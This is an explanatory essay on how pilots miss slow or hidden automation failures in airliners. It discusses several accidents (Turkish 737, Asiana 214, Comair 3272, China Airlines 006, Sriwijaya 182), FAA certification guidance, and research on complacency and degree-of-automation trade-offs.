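Controllers had directed the aircraft onto its final course closer to the runway than their procedures intended, so it had to descend steeply and slow down at the same time. The crew wanted idle thrust, and for about the first 75 seconds the wrong mode provided it. The pilots could detect the fault from the aircraft's behaviour alone only by noticing that the thrust did not increase when it should have.

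The crew had other signs of trouble. The landing gear warning had sounded repeatedly at heights where it made no sense, and the captain and the safety pilot both mentioned the radio altimeter. An attempt to engage the second autopilot failed, and guidance bars disappeared from the captain's display. But these signs pointed to a faulty altimeter. The 737's manuals did not mention that the autothrottle depended on the left one, and they gave pilots reason to think that the right-side systems were flying the aircraft. The Dutch Safety Board found that only "RETARD" indicated the wrong autothrottle mode.

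The airline's manual required pilots to call out mode changes, but some of its 737 pilots only checked them silently, as Boeing's manual specified. The cockpit recording contains no calls of mode changes. As the speed fell below 144 knots, the crew were working through the landing checklist late. They had spent nine seconds trying to arm the speed brakes, and the captain asked the safety pilot to warn the cabin crew. At 500 feet the captain called out the height from one side of the display. The speed, about 125 knots, was shown directly across from it on the other side.

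The airline's rules called for a go-around at 1,000 feet because the aircraft was too fast, the engines were at idle, the flaps were not fully set, and the checklist was unfinished. Following those rules would have protected the crew from a fault they did not understand, because they could have relied on a simpler check at a fixed height instead of having to diagnose the autothrottle.

### Asiana 214

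On 6 July 2013, an Asiana Boeing 777 approached San Francisco in clear weather with 307 people on board. The radio glide path was out of service, so the crew had to judge the descent by eye. The pilot flying was a captain training on the 777, the pilot monitoring was an instructor, and another pilot was observing.

The aircraft was too high, so the pilot flying selected flight level change to descend faster. In this mode, the autothrottle sets a thrust and the autopilot holds the speed by raising or lowering the nose. But the aircraft was below the altitude set on the panel, so the automation started to climb. According to SKYbrary's *B772, San Francisco CA USA, 2013 (LOC HF FIRE AW)*, the pilot then disconnected the autopilot and pulled the throttles to idle, and the autothrottle changed to "HOLD", a mode in which it does not control speed. None of the three pilots noticed the change.

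"HOLD" lets pilots adjust thrust for a moment without disengaging the autothrottle. Roger Cox, who led the operational side of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigation, explains that pilots of older aircraft had to disengage it. With "HOLD", the autothrottle detects the pilot's hand on the levers and stops moving them. In this case, it stopped with the levers at idle and did not resume control.

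The times below come mainly from recorder readings that the investigators released in the days after the accident, and they are approximate.

| Before impact | Height | Speed | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 82 seconds | 1,600 feet | | The pilot disconnects the autopilot. "HOLD" appears soon afterwards |
| 54 seconds | 1,000 feet | 149 knots | Throttles at idle |
| 34 seconds | 500 feet | about 137 knots, the target | Descending at 1,200 feet a minute, throttles still at idle |
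| 16 seconds | 200 feet | 118 knots | The crew become aware that they are low and slow |
| 7 seconds | 90 feet | 110 knots | The pilot monitoring calls "speed" and adds go-around thrust |
| 3 seconds | | 103 knots | Lowest speed, after the stick shaker has activated |

The aircraft struck a seawall short of the runway. The crash killed three passengers and seriously injured 49 people, according to the NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014).

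The speed fell 34 knots below the target in about half a minute. "HOLD" had been on the display for about a minute before the crew became aware of the problem, with 16 seconds left. They added thrust about nine seconds later. By then the aircraft was below 100 feet, too low to climb away because engines at idle take several seconds to build up thrust.

At 500 feet the speed was briefly correct at 137 knots, so a pilot who checked only the speed would have seen nothing wrong. The sign of trouble was the combination of a correct speed, idle thrust and a descent much steeper than the path required. The crew did not make the callouts required at that height, and the approach did not meet the airline's criteria for continuing.

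The crew also came close to accidentally restoring speed control. Each pilot had a switch for the flight director, which displays steering guidance. With the autopilot off, turning both switches off returns the 777's autothrottle to its speed mode. According to the NTSB, the pilot flying called for the flight director to be off, but the two switches were never off at the same time. Some crews had an informal habit of switching both off and then one back on, though not on this kind of approach. The 777 manuals did not mention the effect on the autothrottle, making it another hidden condition of the sort Degani and Heymann describe.

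### Poor monitoring or confusing design

Neither investigation attributed the accident entirely to the crew or entirely to the automation. The NTSB said the probable cause of the Asiana accident was the crew's mismanaged descent, the pilot's unintended deactivation of automatic speed control, inadequate monitoring of airspeed and a late go-around. It said the complexity of the autothrottle and autopilot, and their inadequate description in Boeing's documents and Asiana's training, contributed to the accident. Its acting chairman, Christopher Hart, said the crew "over-relied on automated systems without fully understanding how they interacted", as reported in Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NTSB* (2014).

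Asiana accepted some of the blame but argued that the design deserved more of it. According to GBH's *NTSB* (2014), the airline argued that its pilots had reasonably expected the autothrottle to keep the aircraft fast enough, and that Boeing should have designed it to maintain speed after a pilot put it in "HOLD". Boeing disputed that the automation had contributed and pointed to its long record of safe landings. AIN's *Asiana 214* notes that the NTSB addressed its 27 recommendations to the aviation regulator and Boeing as well as the airline.

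Boeing had considered the fault in the Amsterdam case years earlier, in 2004, when a company safety board discussed two flights on which false radio heights had closed the throttles at 2,100 and 1,200 feet. The company board concluded that this was not a safety problem, partly because the pilots had enough warnings to step in. The Dutch Safety Board disagreed, saying that Boeing should have told airlines and pilots about the effect on the autothrottle, and that the cockpit warnings had not been sufficient for the Amsterdam crew to recognise the loss of speed early.

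Some evidence supports Boeing's confidence in pilots. The aircraft that crashed had shown the same fault on each of the two preceding days, and both crews disconnected the automation and landed. Four more crews did the same in incidents reported after the accident. In those four incidents, however, the aircraft was already established on the descent path, so idle thrust would have quickly caused a noticeable, unwanted loss of speed. The Amsterdam crew encountered the fault when idle thrust looked normal, and in that harder case Boeing's confidence proved misplaced.

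The number of reports was also a poor guide to the risk. Boeing received two reports of the throttles closing in this way in 2008. Yet the accident aircraft alone recorded 148 false radio heights in 1,143 flights, and pilots had reported only a few of them. Crews who recover easily may not think the event is worth reporting, which leaves the manufacturer with little evidence until a crew fails to recover.

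Better monitoring or better design could have prevented these accidents, so comparing how dependable each remedy is helps more than asking which failure was the cause. A pilot who had kept checking speed and thrust would have caught both problems in time. An autothrottle that compared its two altimeters would have caught one, and an autothrottle that left "HOLD" when the speed fell too low would have caught the other. The eye-tracking study found that experienced pilots often miss mode changes, so a design that relies on their reading one word at a busy moment has a known weakness. Design changes have limits too. In 2006, Boeing introduced software that compared the altimeters, but about 1,200 older aircraft could not use it, and tests after the accident showed that it did not always prevent the unwanted mode.

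### What certification guidance asks

The current US rule, *Flight guidance system* in the eCFR, addresses much of this. Manufacturers must design the automation to minimise crew errors and confusion about its behaviour. They must provide indications of the current mode, including armed modes, transitions and reversions, and may not rely on the position of a switch to do so. They must also provide a means to keep the aircraft from straying too far outside its normal speed range while the automation is in use, and to stop the automation from guiding it to an unsafe speed. The text dates from 2006, after Boeing designed the autothrottles involved in both accidents.

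The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Approval of Flight Guidance Systems* (2014) describes one acceptable way to comply with the agency's requirements. Active and armed modes should appear in different places and colours. When an armed mode becomes active, the display should draw attention to the change, for example with a box or flashing text for about ten seconds. The guidance acknowledges that an annunciation alone may not be clear or noticeable enough to make the crew aware of a mode change, especially when they are busy. Designers should consider what happens if the crew miss a change, and add an alert if the consequences warrant one. The guidance reserves sounds for special cases, because pilots would soon learn to ignore a chime that accompanied every mode change.

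Under the guidance, the display should also make it clear when the automation departs from an altitude or speed the pilot has set, as happened to the crew who climbed through 27,000 feet. If the autopilot has been compensating for an abnormal condition and may disengage with the aircraft out of balance, the pilots should get an alert before it does. The FAA calls this principle "bark before bite". It addresses Bainbridge's worry that automation can camouflage a fault.

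The crew must receive a caution when the autothrottle disengages. That requirement would not have covered either accident, because both autothrottles stayed engaged and had only stopped controlling speed. Low-speed protection is more relevant because it responds to a loss of speed whatever the cause. The FAA asks for a visible and audible alert when such protection is active for a sustained period. It also accepts designs in which the autothrottle "wakes up" by itself at an unsafe speed, provided the crew can tell that this has happened and why. The 777 had such a function, but it did not work in "HOLD" mode.

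On the Turkish 737, the flashing amber frame was the only new low-speed alert before the stick shaker, and it was visual. The Dutch Safety Board recommended that Boeing and the regulators assess an audible warning and require it if it proved effective. If one had sounded when the frame turned amber, the crew would have had nine more seconds, starting at about 570 feet and 126 knots, while the aircraft was still flying normally. They would still have had to hold the throttles forward or disconnect the autothrottle.

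## How well people detect rare automation failures

The certification guidance assumes that crews will sometimes miss a mode change. Psychologists have staged failures in laboratories and flight simulators to measure how often people miss such events. Participants often miss failures in equipment that normally works. Researchers disagree about why, and about how far the results apply to trained airline crews.

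### Complacency in the laboratory

In the 1970s, NASA's incident reporting system had a category for "complacency", which its coding manual linked to "an unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state". *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported the first experimental evidence that automation could produce complacency. Forty people took part in its two experiments, using a flight simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes a similar experiment with 24 adults in detail.

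The participants used a joystick to keep a target centred and moved fuel between tanks to keep two of the tanks at a set level. Meanwhile, a computer monitored four gauges. In each ten-minute block, a gauge pointer shifted from its normal position 16 times. When the computer detected a shift, a red light came on and the computer corrected the fault in four seconds. When it missed a shift, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press a key.

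For half the participants, the computer's reliability stayed constant. It caught 14 of the 16 malfunctions in every block for some of them and 9 of 16 for the others. For the other half, it alternated between these two levels every ten minutes. After 40 minutes, participants with variable automation were catching more than 80 percent of the malfunctions that the computer missed. Those with constant automation caught far fewer, and the gap lasted to the end of the experiment.

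People using automation with constant reliability did equally badly whether it caught 14 malfunctions or 9, so they seem to have become complacent because the automation was consistent rather than because it was good. The researchers had told everyone that it was not completely reliable and that they had to supervise it, but this general warning did not prevent the problem.

Routine results can hide this kind of lapse. If the automation catches a share *r* of the malfunctions and the person catches a share *h* of the rest, then:

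share caught by either = *r* + (1 − *r*) × *h*

If automation detects 87.5 percent of faults, a person who detects 80 percent of the rest brings the total to 97.5 percent, and one who detects only 30 percent brings it to about 91 percent. The gap is much larger when the automation stops working, because the totals fall to 80 and 30 percent. The researchers simulated this by switching the automation off for the last 20 minutes. People who had worked with automation of constant reliability improved, but still did not match the others.

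Two failures every ten minutes is far more than any airline pilot sees. In 1996 Molloy and Parasuraman came closer to cockpit conditions by giving people a single failure to detect in a session. People who were also doing other tasks were less likely to detect the failure if it occurred late in the session than if it occurred early.

### Why people miss failures

The oldest explanation for missed failures is a loss of vigilance. In the 1940s Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock-like pointer for two hours, and they missed more of its rare double jumps after the first half hour. Bainbridge relied on this research when she doubted that anyone could watch a quiet display effectively for more than half an hour. Some psychologists later proposed that monotony makes people "mindless", so they stop making an effort. *The Vigilance Decrement Reflects Limitations in Effortful Attention, Not Mindlessness*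 (Grier, Warm and colleagues, 2003) tested this by measuring the workload and stress that people felt during two kinds of vigilance task. It concluded that watching for rare signals is hard work that people cannot sustain, which would mean that telling pilots to try harder will not help for long.

Fatigue from watching cannot explain all of Parasuraman and colleagues' results, because both groups watched the gauges for the same length of time. When people had only the gauges to watch, they detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the automation's reliability varied. They had trouble when they had to do other work at the same time.

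A second explanation is that people sensibly direct their attention to whatever needs it most. Neville Moray, a psychologist who studied how operators monitor machines, argued that nobody should call an operator complacent without first working out how often an ideal operator would check the machine. The instructions in the 1992 experiment partly support this view, since the researchers told participants to focus on the joystick and the fuel. But people whose automation missed seven malfunctions every ten minutes had good reason to watch it closely, and they did no better than people whose automation missed two. Parasuraman and colleagues suggested that people form a fixed opinion of a device when they first use it and keep it as long as the device behaves consistently.

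Airline pilots have trouble allocating their attention sensibly when a failure is rare but does harm quickly. Suppose a failure occurs once in 100,000 flight hours and leaves the pilot 15 seconds to intervene. To be sure of seeing it in that time, the pilot must look at least every 15 seconds, or 240 times an hour, which comes to 24 million looks for each failure. Almost any other use of the pilot's attention would seem better, but a pilot who looks only once a minute will usually be too late.

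A third explanation is that people using automation understand the situation less well when it fails. Situation awareness means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what will happen next. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), Endsley and Kiris had people do a navigation task with help from an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to reach a decision. When the system failed, people with poorer situation awareness took longer to decide what to do. People lost less situation awareness when they had kept more control over the decisions. Endsley and Kiris thought the loss most likely came from passively receiving answers instead of actively working them out.

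These explanations mostly apply to different parts of the time a pilot needs to intervene, although they are often presented as rivals. Pilots notice a failure later when their vigilance drops or they are attending to other tasks. Poor situation awareness also adds to the time they need to diagnose the failure and decide what to do, so a loud alert may not shorten that part of the delay.

Giving people some of the work back may help with both. *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996) found that people monitored automation better when the system adjusted how it shared tasks with them. The 1992 report also found no lasting harm when people took back a task after ten minutes of automation. But ten minutes is short compared with a cruise of several hours, and the participants knew when they would take over.

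### What airline pilots think about

Casner and Schooler (2014), in *Thoughts in Flight*, studied what pilots do with the attention that automation frees. Eighteen Boeing 747-400 pilots, with an average of about 11,000 flight hours, flew an arrival into New York in a full simulator. They had to cross one waypoint at 16,000 feet and another at 6,000 feet and 250 knots. They could let the FMS manage the descent or select each altitude and speed themselves. Every two minutes, an experimenter asked whether they were thinking about the task at hand, something else to do with the flight, or something unrelated. Each pilot answered eight times, for a total of 144 answers.

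| Situation when the experimenter asked | Task at hand | Other flight-related thoughts | Unrelated thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot selecting altitudes and speeds | 50% | 29% | 21% |
| FMS managing the descent | 27% | 56% | 18% |
| On the way to missing a crossing restriction | 50% | 43% | 7% |
| On the way to meeting it | 26% | 53% | 21% |
| A pilot operating the automation controls | 47% | 51% | 2% |
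| Neither pilot operating them | 24% | 52% | 25% |

The pilots thought ahead more when the flight management system (FMS) managed the descent, as advocates of automation had hoped. Their minds wandered about as often at either level of automation. Mind wandering varied instead with whether the flight was going well and whether the pilots had something to do. The comparison does not establish the effects of automation, because the pilots chose the level themselves and only 24 answers came from the lower level.

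Casner and Schooler took it as a sign of discipline that the pilots mostly let their minds wander at good moments. That works only if pilots can tell which moments are good. The crew who climbed past 27,000 feet and the crew who approached Paris with the wrong altimeter setting both believed that their flights were going to plan. When a fault is hidden, pilots still think the flight is going well, and that belief seems to make their minds more likely to wander.

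The figures probably understate how much pilots' minds wander on ordinary flights, because these pilots knew that researchers were observing them and were flying a short, demanding arrival instead of a long cruise. Casner and Schooler did not test the pilots' awareness or give them a failure to detect, so the study cannot show how many failures pilots would miss while their minds wandered. Casner and colleagues (2014) linked unrelated thoughts to weaker performance on the mental tasks of manual flight, such as tracking the aircraft's position without a map.

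### Events that pilots miss in simulators

*Identifying Black Swans in NextGen* (Wickens, Hooey and colleagues, 2009) estimated how often pilots miss unexpected events by combining 25 studies that used realistic flight simulations. On average, pilots missed 32 percent of the events. These included aircraft on the runway, obstacles in the flight path, warning lights and severe weather alerts, so the figure is not a rate for automation failures alone.

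Pilots missed 47 percent of events in cruise, 39 percent on arrival or approach and 20 percent while taxiing. They missed 50 percent during departures, but that figure came from a single study with eight pilots.

Pilots missed half of the events outside the window when the event was the first abnormal one in the experiment, but 23 percent when something else had already gone wrong. For events inside the cockpit, they missed 41 percent in both cases. Wickens and colleagues had not expected this and suspected that other differences between the studies had obscured the effect of surprise. Many of the first-surprise studies also used a "highway in the sky", a display that draws the intended path as a tunnel and tends to hold the pilot's gaze. Pilots missed 55 percent of first surprises outside the window with this display and 33 percent without it.

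Wickens and colleagues had also hoped to include accident reports. They found that in nearly all of them the pilots eventually noticed the problem, very quickly if it affected how the aircraft handled. So in practice, a missed event is usually one that the crew noticed too late. Their computer model likewise counts an event as missed if a simulated eye moving around the cockpit does not reach it within 7.5 seconds. Where the eye goes depends on how conspicuous a place is, how often the pilot expects something to change there, how much the information is worth, and how much effort it takes to look.

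A simpler model shows how strongly the result depends on the time allowed. If a pilot looks at a display at random moments, with an average of *m* seconds between looks, the chance of not looking at it within *t* seconds is:

chance of no look = e^(−*t*/*m*)

If a pilot looks at random times, on average every 10 seconds, the chance of not looking at all is 47 percent during a 7.5-second window and 5 percent during a 30-second window. These are best-case figures because they assume the pilot detects the failure whenever they look.

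The full model predicted which conditions in the 25 studies would be worse, and came within 14 percentage points of the observed rate in each of six conditions. Its 7.5-second limit had no independent basis and was chosen because it fitted earlier data well. The model is therefore better suited to comparing cockpit designs than to estimating how many seconds a crew needs.

### Does more automation make failures worse?

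All of this suggests that automation improves ordinary performance but makes its own failures harder to handle. Researchers call this trade-off the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. To test for it, they compare systems by their "degree of automation", which rises as a system does more of the work at a given stage or takes over later stages. A NASA presentation illustrates this with a collision-avoidance aid. At the lowest degree, the aid displays all nearby aircraft. At successively higher degrees, it shows only the most threatening one, offers options such as climbing or turning left, or tells the pilot to climb.

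Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, summarise a meta-analysis of 18 experiments that three of them had helped to publish in 2014. Few of the original studies had reported the size of their effects, so the meta-analysis used ranks. For each experiment it compared the order of the systems by degree of automation with their order on some measure of performance, using a statistic called Kendall's tau:

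τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

A value of +1 means performance improved with every step up in automation, and −1 means it worsened with every step. The average was +0.51 for routine performance and −0.34 for manual performance after the automation failed. An experiment with three systems would give about −0.33 if performance after a failure got worse in two of the three comparisons and better in the other. Situation awareness also tended to fall as automation increased, with an average of −0.29. Workload fell too, though that result was weaker.

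The trade-off looked much steeper where automation moved from analysing information to choosing actions. Across the six experiments that crossed this boundary, the average for routine performance rose to +0.68, and the average after a failure dropped to −0.90. The researchers proposed that people keep the situation in mind when they choose actions themselves. This fits Endsley and Kiris's findings, but only two of the six experiments measured manual performance after a breakdown, so the −0.90 is weak evidence for a design rule.

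Results also varied widely between studies. Endsley and Kaber again tested a range of divisions of work between person and computer in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999). In the meta-analysis, their experiment showed almost no relationship between the degree of automation and performance after a failure, and situation awareness improved with more automation. Tau measures only the direction of a change, so the meta-analysis also does not show whether more automation delays recovery by half a second or half a minute.

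### The dispute over trained operators

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, looked for the lumberjack effect among professionals. Licensed nuclear plant crews carried out realistic procedures in a full simulator, with different amounts of help from a computerised procedure system. Their situation awareness rose with more automation, although the lumberjack effect predicts a fall. The degree of automation had no detectable effect on workload or on how well crews handled failures. Jamieson and Skraaning advised designers to be cautious about applying results from simple tasks to complex work.

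Jamieson and Skraaning had doubted the theory for some time. *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018) lists their nuclear simulator studies going back to 1997 and describes four of them as a "road to disillusionment". In an earlier exchange, they argued that complex systems differ from simple ones in kind, not just in degree, so nobody can predict how operators will perform in one by extrapolating from the other.

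The most important objection in the reply by Wickens and colleagues was that the lumberjack effect concerns failures of the automation itself. In the nuclear experiment, a valve in the plant failed to close, while the computerised procedure system helping the crew kept working. One would expect an aid that keeps working to help a crew deal with a fault elsewhere, or at least not to hinder them.

They also disputed the measure of situation awareness, which tested whether operators knew which plant readings were important. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. However, the crews' own ratings of how far out of the loop they felt followed the predicted trend. The experiment did not measure routine performance, so it could not compare gains in normal work with losses after a failure. With eight crews in each condition, it may also have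 been too small, because a simple paired comparison of eight crews reliably detects only differences larger than one standard deviation.

The objection about the valve is convincing, and it limits what the nuclear study can show about autopilot failures. The study still bears on flying, because crews often face a fault elsewhere in the aircraft while the automation works normally. Bainbridge gives similar examples of pilots who planned further ahead in an emergency when the autopilot was on. Wickens and colleagues acknowledged that the meta-analysis contained few studies of real operators in complex settings and said it was an open question whether its findings apply to such work. Students took part in 14 of its 18 experiments. Of the nine that measured performance after a breakdown, only one used professionals (air traffic controllers), and their results showed no trade-off.

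The debate has since shifted to what counts as a failure. Skraaning and Jamieson examined several airline accidents to show how complicated automation failures are in practice. In a typical experiment, the automation stops or misses something it should have caught. The crews at Amsterdam and San Francisco instead had to recognise that an autothrottle working as designed was doing the wrong thing, which is probably harder than noticing that it has stopped.

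### From students to two-pilot crews

Airline pilots differ from laboratory participants in ways that should help them detect failures. The people in the 1992 experiment had ten minutes of practice, while pilots train for years, know which combinations of speed and thrust make sense, and follow procedures that require checks at fixed points. Pilots also have far more at stake than a student in an experiment.

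Pilots work in less favourable conditions than laboratory participants. Someone in the laboratory who misses a failure may see another within minutes, but a pilot can work for years without meeting a particular fault. Pilots in a simulator also tend to expect something to go wrong. If the difference between first and later unexpected events outside the cockpit window is a guide, experiments that repeat failures make people look more alert than they would be on an ordinary flight. The 747-400 eye-tracking study showed that experience does not remove the problem.

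The second pilot is harder to account for. Casner and Schooler's participants flew with a colleague who was working for the researchers, so the study did not test how a real crew shares the monitoring. If each pilot misses a share *p* of events, and the correlation between their misses is *ρ*, then:

share both miss = *p*² + *ρ* × *p* × (1 − *p*)

If each pilot misses 32 percent of events, the average in the simulator studies, two pilots whose misses are unrelated would both miss about 10 percent. With a correlation of 0.5 between their misses, they would both miss about 21 percent. Nobody has established the correlation for airline crews, but it is probably well above zero, because the two pilots get busy at the same time, hold the same beliefs about what the aircraft is doing and, as Jarvis found, shift their gaze in similar ways when the autopilot is on.

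Crews can reduce this overlap by dividing up what they watch and talking about it. Casner and Schooler cite a 2006 experiment by Casner in which pilots flew under visual flight rules with advanced navigation equipment. Even perfunctory conversation about where they were and where they were going restored the awareness that pilots had seemed to lose when using the equipment.

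## How a slow deviation stays hidden

In most experiments on missed failures, the evidence was something in plain view, such as a gauge pointer out of position. But an autopilot that corrects for a fault can keep the evidence off the instruments pilots watch most. Bainbridge called this effect camouflage.

If ice builds up unevenly on the wings and the aircraft tends to roll left, the autopilot turns the control wheel to the right, which moves the ailerons, the hinged panels that roll the aircraft. As the ice thickens, the autopilot turns the wheel further. The attitude indicator shows nothing unusual, but less and less control remains for correcting anything else. A pilot flying by hand would feel a growing force on the wheel, while one supervising the autopilot would have to notice that the wheel was off centre.

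If the disturbance grows steadily, then:

control margin left = *M* − *k* × *t*

Here *M* is the most the autopilot can correct, *k* is how fast the disturbance grows, and *t* is the time since it began. If *M* is 20 degrees of wheel movement and *k* is 0.2 degrees a second, the aircraft holds its attitude for 100 seconds and then begins to roll. After 90 seconds, the autopilot has used nine-tenths of its available correction, but a pilot watching only the attitude would see a normal flight.

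Designers limit how hard an autopilot can push so that a faulty one cannot throw the aircraft out of control. If a disturbance requires more correction than that limit allows, the aircraft starts to deviate even though the autopilot is still correcting. If the autopilot then disconnects, its correction disappears at once, and the pilots take over an aircraft that is out of balance and often close to a stall or steeply banked.

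Most alerts come late in this sequence because they respond to speed, bank or the angle at which the wing meets the air, and the autopilot has been holding some of these near normal.

### How much time a drift leaves

For a deviation that grows at a constant rate, the time left after a pilot notices it is:

time left = (*L* − *d*) ÷ *r*

*L* is the size of the deviation at which the aircraft becomes unrecoverable, *d* is the size at which the pilot notices it, and *r* is the rate at which it grows. Suppose an aircraft is losing 1 knot a second and has a 30-knot margin. A pilot who notices when it is 10 knots slow has 20 seconds left, and one who notices when it is 25 knots slow has 5. A jet engine may need about 8 seconds to accelerate from idle, so in the second case thrust alone would come too late. The pilot would also have to lower the nose, which loses height.

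The formula also shows that a slow deviation is not dangerous in itself. If the speed fell half as fast, a pilot who noticed it at 10 knots slow would have 40 seconds instead of 20. But if the pilot did not notice until the aircraft was 20 knots slow, 20 seconds would be left again.

A slow change can escape the pilots' sense of balance as well as their attention. Without a view outside, people generally cannot feel a roll slower than about 2 degrees a second. At 1 degree a second, an aircraft goes from level to a 45-degree bank in 45 seconds. *Improving Flightcrew Awareness during Autopilot Operation*, a 2001 FAA policy on certifying autopilots, describes a 1991 incident at 31,000 feet in which the crew saw navigation failure lights, checked their instruments and found the aircraft in a steep right bank. The aircraft lost nearly 10,000 feet before they recovered. The investigation showed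 that an autopilot failure could roll the aircraft so slowly that the crew might barely perceive it.

The formula can overestimate the time pilots have, because *r* may jump when the autopilot disconnects and *L* may shrink without any indication. Both happened on a Comair flight near Detroit.

### Comair 3272

On 9 January 1997, an Embraer EMB-120 twin-propeller airliner carrying 29 people was approaching Detroit in cloud with its autopilot on. A controller told the crew to slow to 150 knots, and they accepted. The flaps were retracted, and the published stall speed in that configuration was 114 knots at 24,000 pounds, so 150 knots seemed to leave plenty of margin.

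The wings had picked up a thin, rough layer of ice that the pilots may have been unable to see, according to the NTSB's *In-Flight Icing Encounter and Uncontrolled Collision with Terrain* (1998). To match the recorded flight in a simulator, investigators had to add as much as 230 units of drag. Certification tests with three-inch ice shapes had produced only 80 units, although part of the difference came from the aircraft's increasing nose-up angle to the oncoming air.

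The flight recorder shows how little time separated an apparently normal turn from the loss of control.

| Time relative to autopilot disconnection | Speed | Left bank | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 seconds before | | | The aircraft begins a left turn to a new heading |
| 14 seconds before | 156 knots | 23° | The autopilot starts turning the wheel right, but the bank keeps steepening |
| 10 seconds before | below 150 knots | | The aircraft drops below its target speed |
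| 8 seconds before | | over 30° | Engine power begins to rise from idle |
| 3 seconds before | | | The captain points out the low-speed indicator |
| 0 | 146 knots | over 45° | The autopilot disconnects and the stick shaker starts |
| 2 seconds after | | about 140° | The nose is 17° below the horizon |
| 5 seconds after | | over 140° | The "bank angle" warning sounds |
| 16 seconds after | | | The recording ends |

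In the 14 seconds before the autopilot disconnected, the bank increased by an average of about 1.6 degrees a second. In the two seconds after, it increased by about 50 degrees a second. The autopilot had been holding the wheel about 18 degrees to the right, and when it disconnected, the wheel swung to about 19 degrees left. The pilots responded within a second but could not regain control, and everyone on board died.

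Simulations suggest that the crew narrowly missed the chance to prevent the upset. With the same ice and the same uneven engine power, adding power three seconds earlier, at 155 knots, prevented the upset and kept the bank within the autopilot's normal limit of 27.5 degrees. Without the effects of ice, the uneven power caused no upset even at 150 knots. The simulators could not accurately reproduce what happened after the autopilot disconnected, so the results are better evidence of how the crew could have avoided the upset than of whether anyone could have recovered from it.

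In the last 15 seconds, the cues in the cockpit included the control wheel turning right while the aircraft was banking left. But the wheel moved less than 10 degrees until about eight seconds before the upset, and by then the pilots were adding power and looking at the speed. The NTSB concluded that if they had been flying by hand, they would probably have felt the force building, and would have increased speed or otherwise avoided the loss of control.

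A later incident supports that conclusion. The pilots of another EMB-120, Westair flight 7233, felt a shudder in icing conditions and disconnected the autopilot themselves. About four seconds later the aircraft began rolling from side to side, and it dropped 600 feet below its assigned altitude, but the pilots kept control. Their speed had been below target for about three and a half minutes, compared with ten seconds on the Comair flight. The comparison is only suggestive, because the Westair crew had also switched on the inflatable boots that break ice off the wings.

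The investigators mainly blamed the US aviation regulator, for its icing standards and for failing to require adequate minimum speeds in ice. The crew's decision to fly so slowly with the flaps up contributed. The FAA's *Embraer EMB-120RT*, the agency's own account of the accident, lists six earlier icing incidents on the type between 1989 and 1995, all involving a loss of speed and a roll. In January 1996 one of the regulator's engineers had raised autopilot use in ice as a problem in a draft report. The official response was to have crews activate the de-icing boots at the first sign of ice, which does not help crews who cannot see the ice.

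### China Airlines 006

A China Airlines crew had minutes to find the problem, rather than the seconds Comair's crew had. On 19 February 1985, a Boeing 747SP from Taipei was cruising at 41,000 feet, northwest of San Francisco, when its outer right engine lost thrust. The other engines pushed its nose to the right. A pilot would normally counter this with the rudder, the hinged surface on the tail, but the autopilot could use only the ailerons and spoilers, which are movable panels on the wings.

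The autopilot was also holding altitude. With less thrust, it could do so only by raising the nose, and the speed fell from about 250 knots. The flight engineer tried to restart the engine, although the aircraft was well above the highest altitude at which a restart was likely to work. The captain concentrated on the engine and the speed, and did not apply rudder.

As the aircraft slowed, its ailerons became less effective, and the autopilot turned the wheel further left until it reached its limit. The aircraft then began to roll right. The captain disconnected the autopilot at about 225 knots, intending to lower the nose and regain speed. The roll steepened, and the aircraft turned over and dived into cloud. The crew recovered at about 9,500 feet, after losing more than 30,000 feet in roughly two and a half minutes. Two people suffered serious injuries, and the dive tore off parts of the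 tail.

US investigators attributed the accident to the captain's preoccupation with the engine and failure to monitor the flight instruments, with over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor. The crew knew from the start that an engine had lost thrust, but not how much of its available control the autopilot was using to compensate. They could have seen this mainly from the control wheel. The same sequence at 4,000 feet, Comair's altitude, would have killed everyone on board.

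### Sriwijaya Air 182

On 9 January 2021, a Sriwijaya Air Boeing 737-500 took off from Jakarta with 62 people on board. As it climbed through about 8,000 feet, the autothrottle tried to reduce thrust on both engines, but friction or binding in the mechanism held the right lever in place. The autothrottle compensated by pulling the left lever back further. The table combines times from Aviation Safety Network's *Loss of control Accident Boeing 737-524 (WL) PK-CLC, Saturday 9 January 2021* and Aviacionline's *Final report on Sriwijaya Air crash blames crew and autothrottle system* (2022). Engine power in the table is fan speed as a percentage of the fan's reference speed.

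| Time relative to autopilot disconnection | Height | Left engine | Right engine | Bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 83 seconds before | about 8,150 feet | about 92% and starting to fall | 92% | |
| 46 seconds before | 9,800 feet | 81% | 92% | 15° right |
| 6 seconds before | 10,550 feet | | 92% | 24° left |
| 0 | 10,700 feet | about 35% | 92% | 37° left |
| 23 seconds after | The recording ends | | | |

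The crew had asked to turn right to a heading of 075 degrees to avoid cloud. The autopilot banked right, but the growing difference in thrust pulled the aircraft left. According to *B735, en-route, north northwest of Jakarta Indonesia, 2021*, a summary of the Indonesian investigation, the heading reached only 046 degrees before the wings levelled and the aircraft began turning left. The pilots were changing their altimeter settings and accepting a new altitude at the time.

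The "bank angle" warning sounded at 37 degrees. The captain then disconnected the autopilot by pressing a trim switch on the wheel, and turned the wheel left for about four seconds, which steepened the left bank to about 49 degrees. He reversed the input, but too late. Investigators thought he might have believed the aircraft was rolling too far to the right. He had commanded a right turn, and the autopilot was holding the wheel to the right to correct the left bank, which could have misled him about which way the aircraft was banking.

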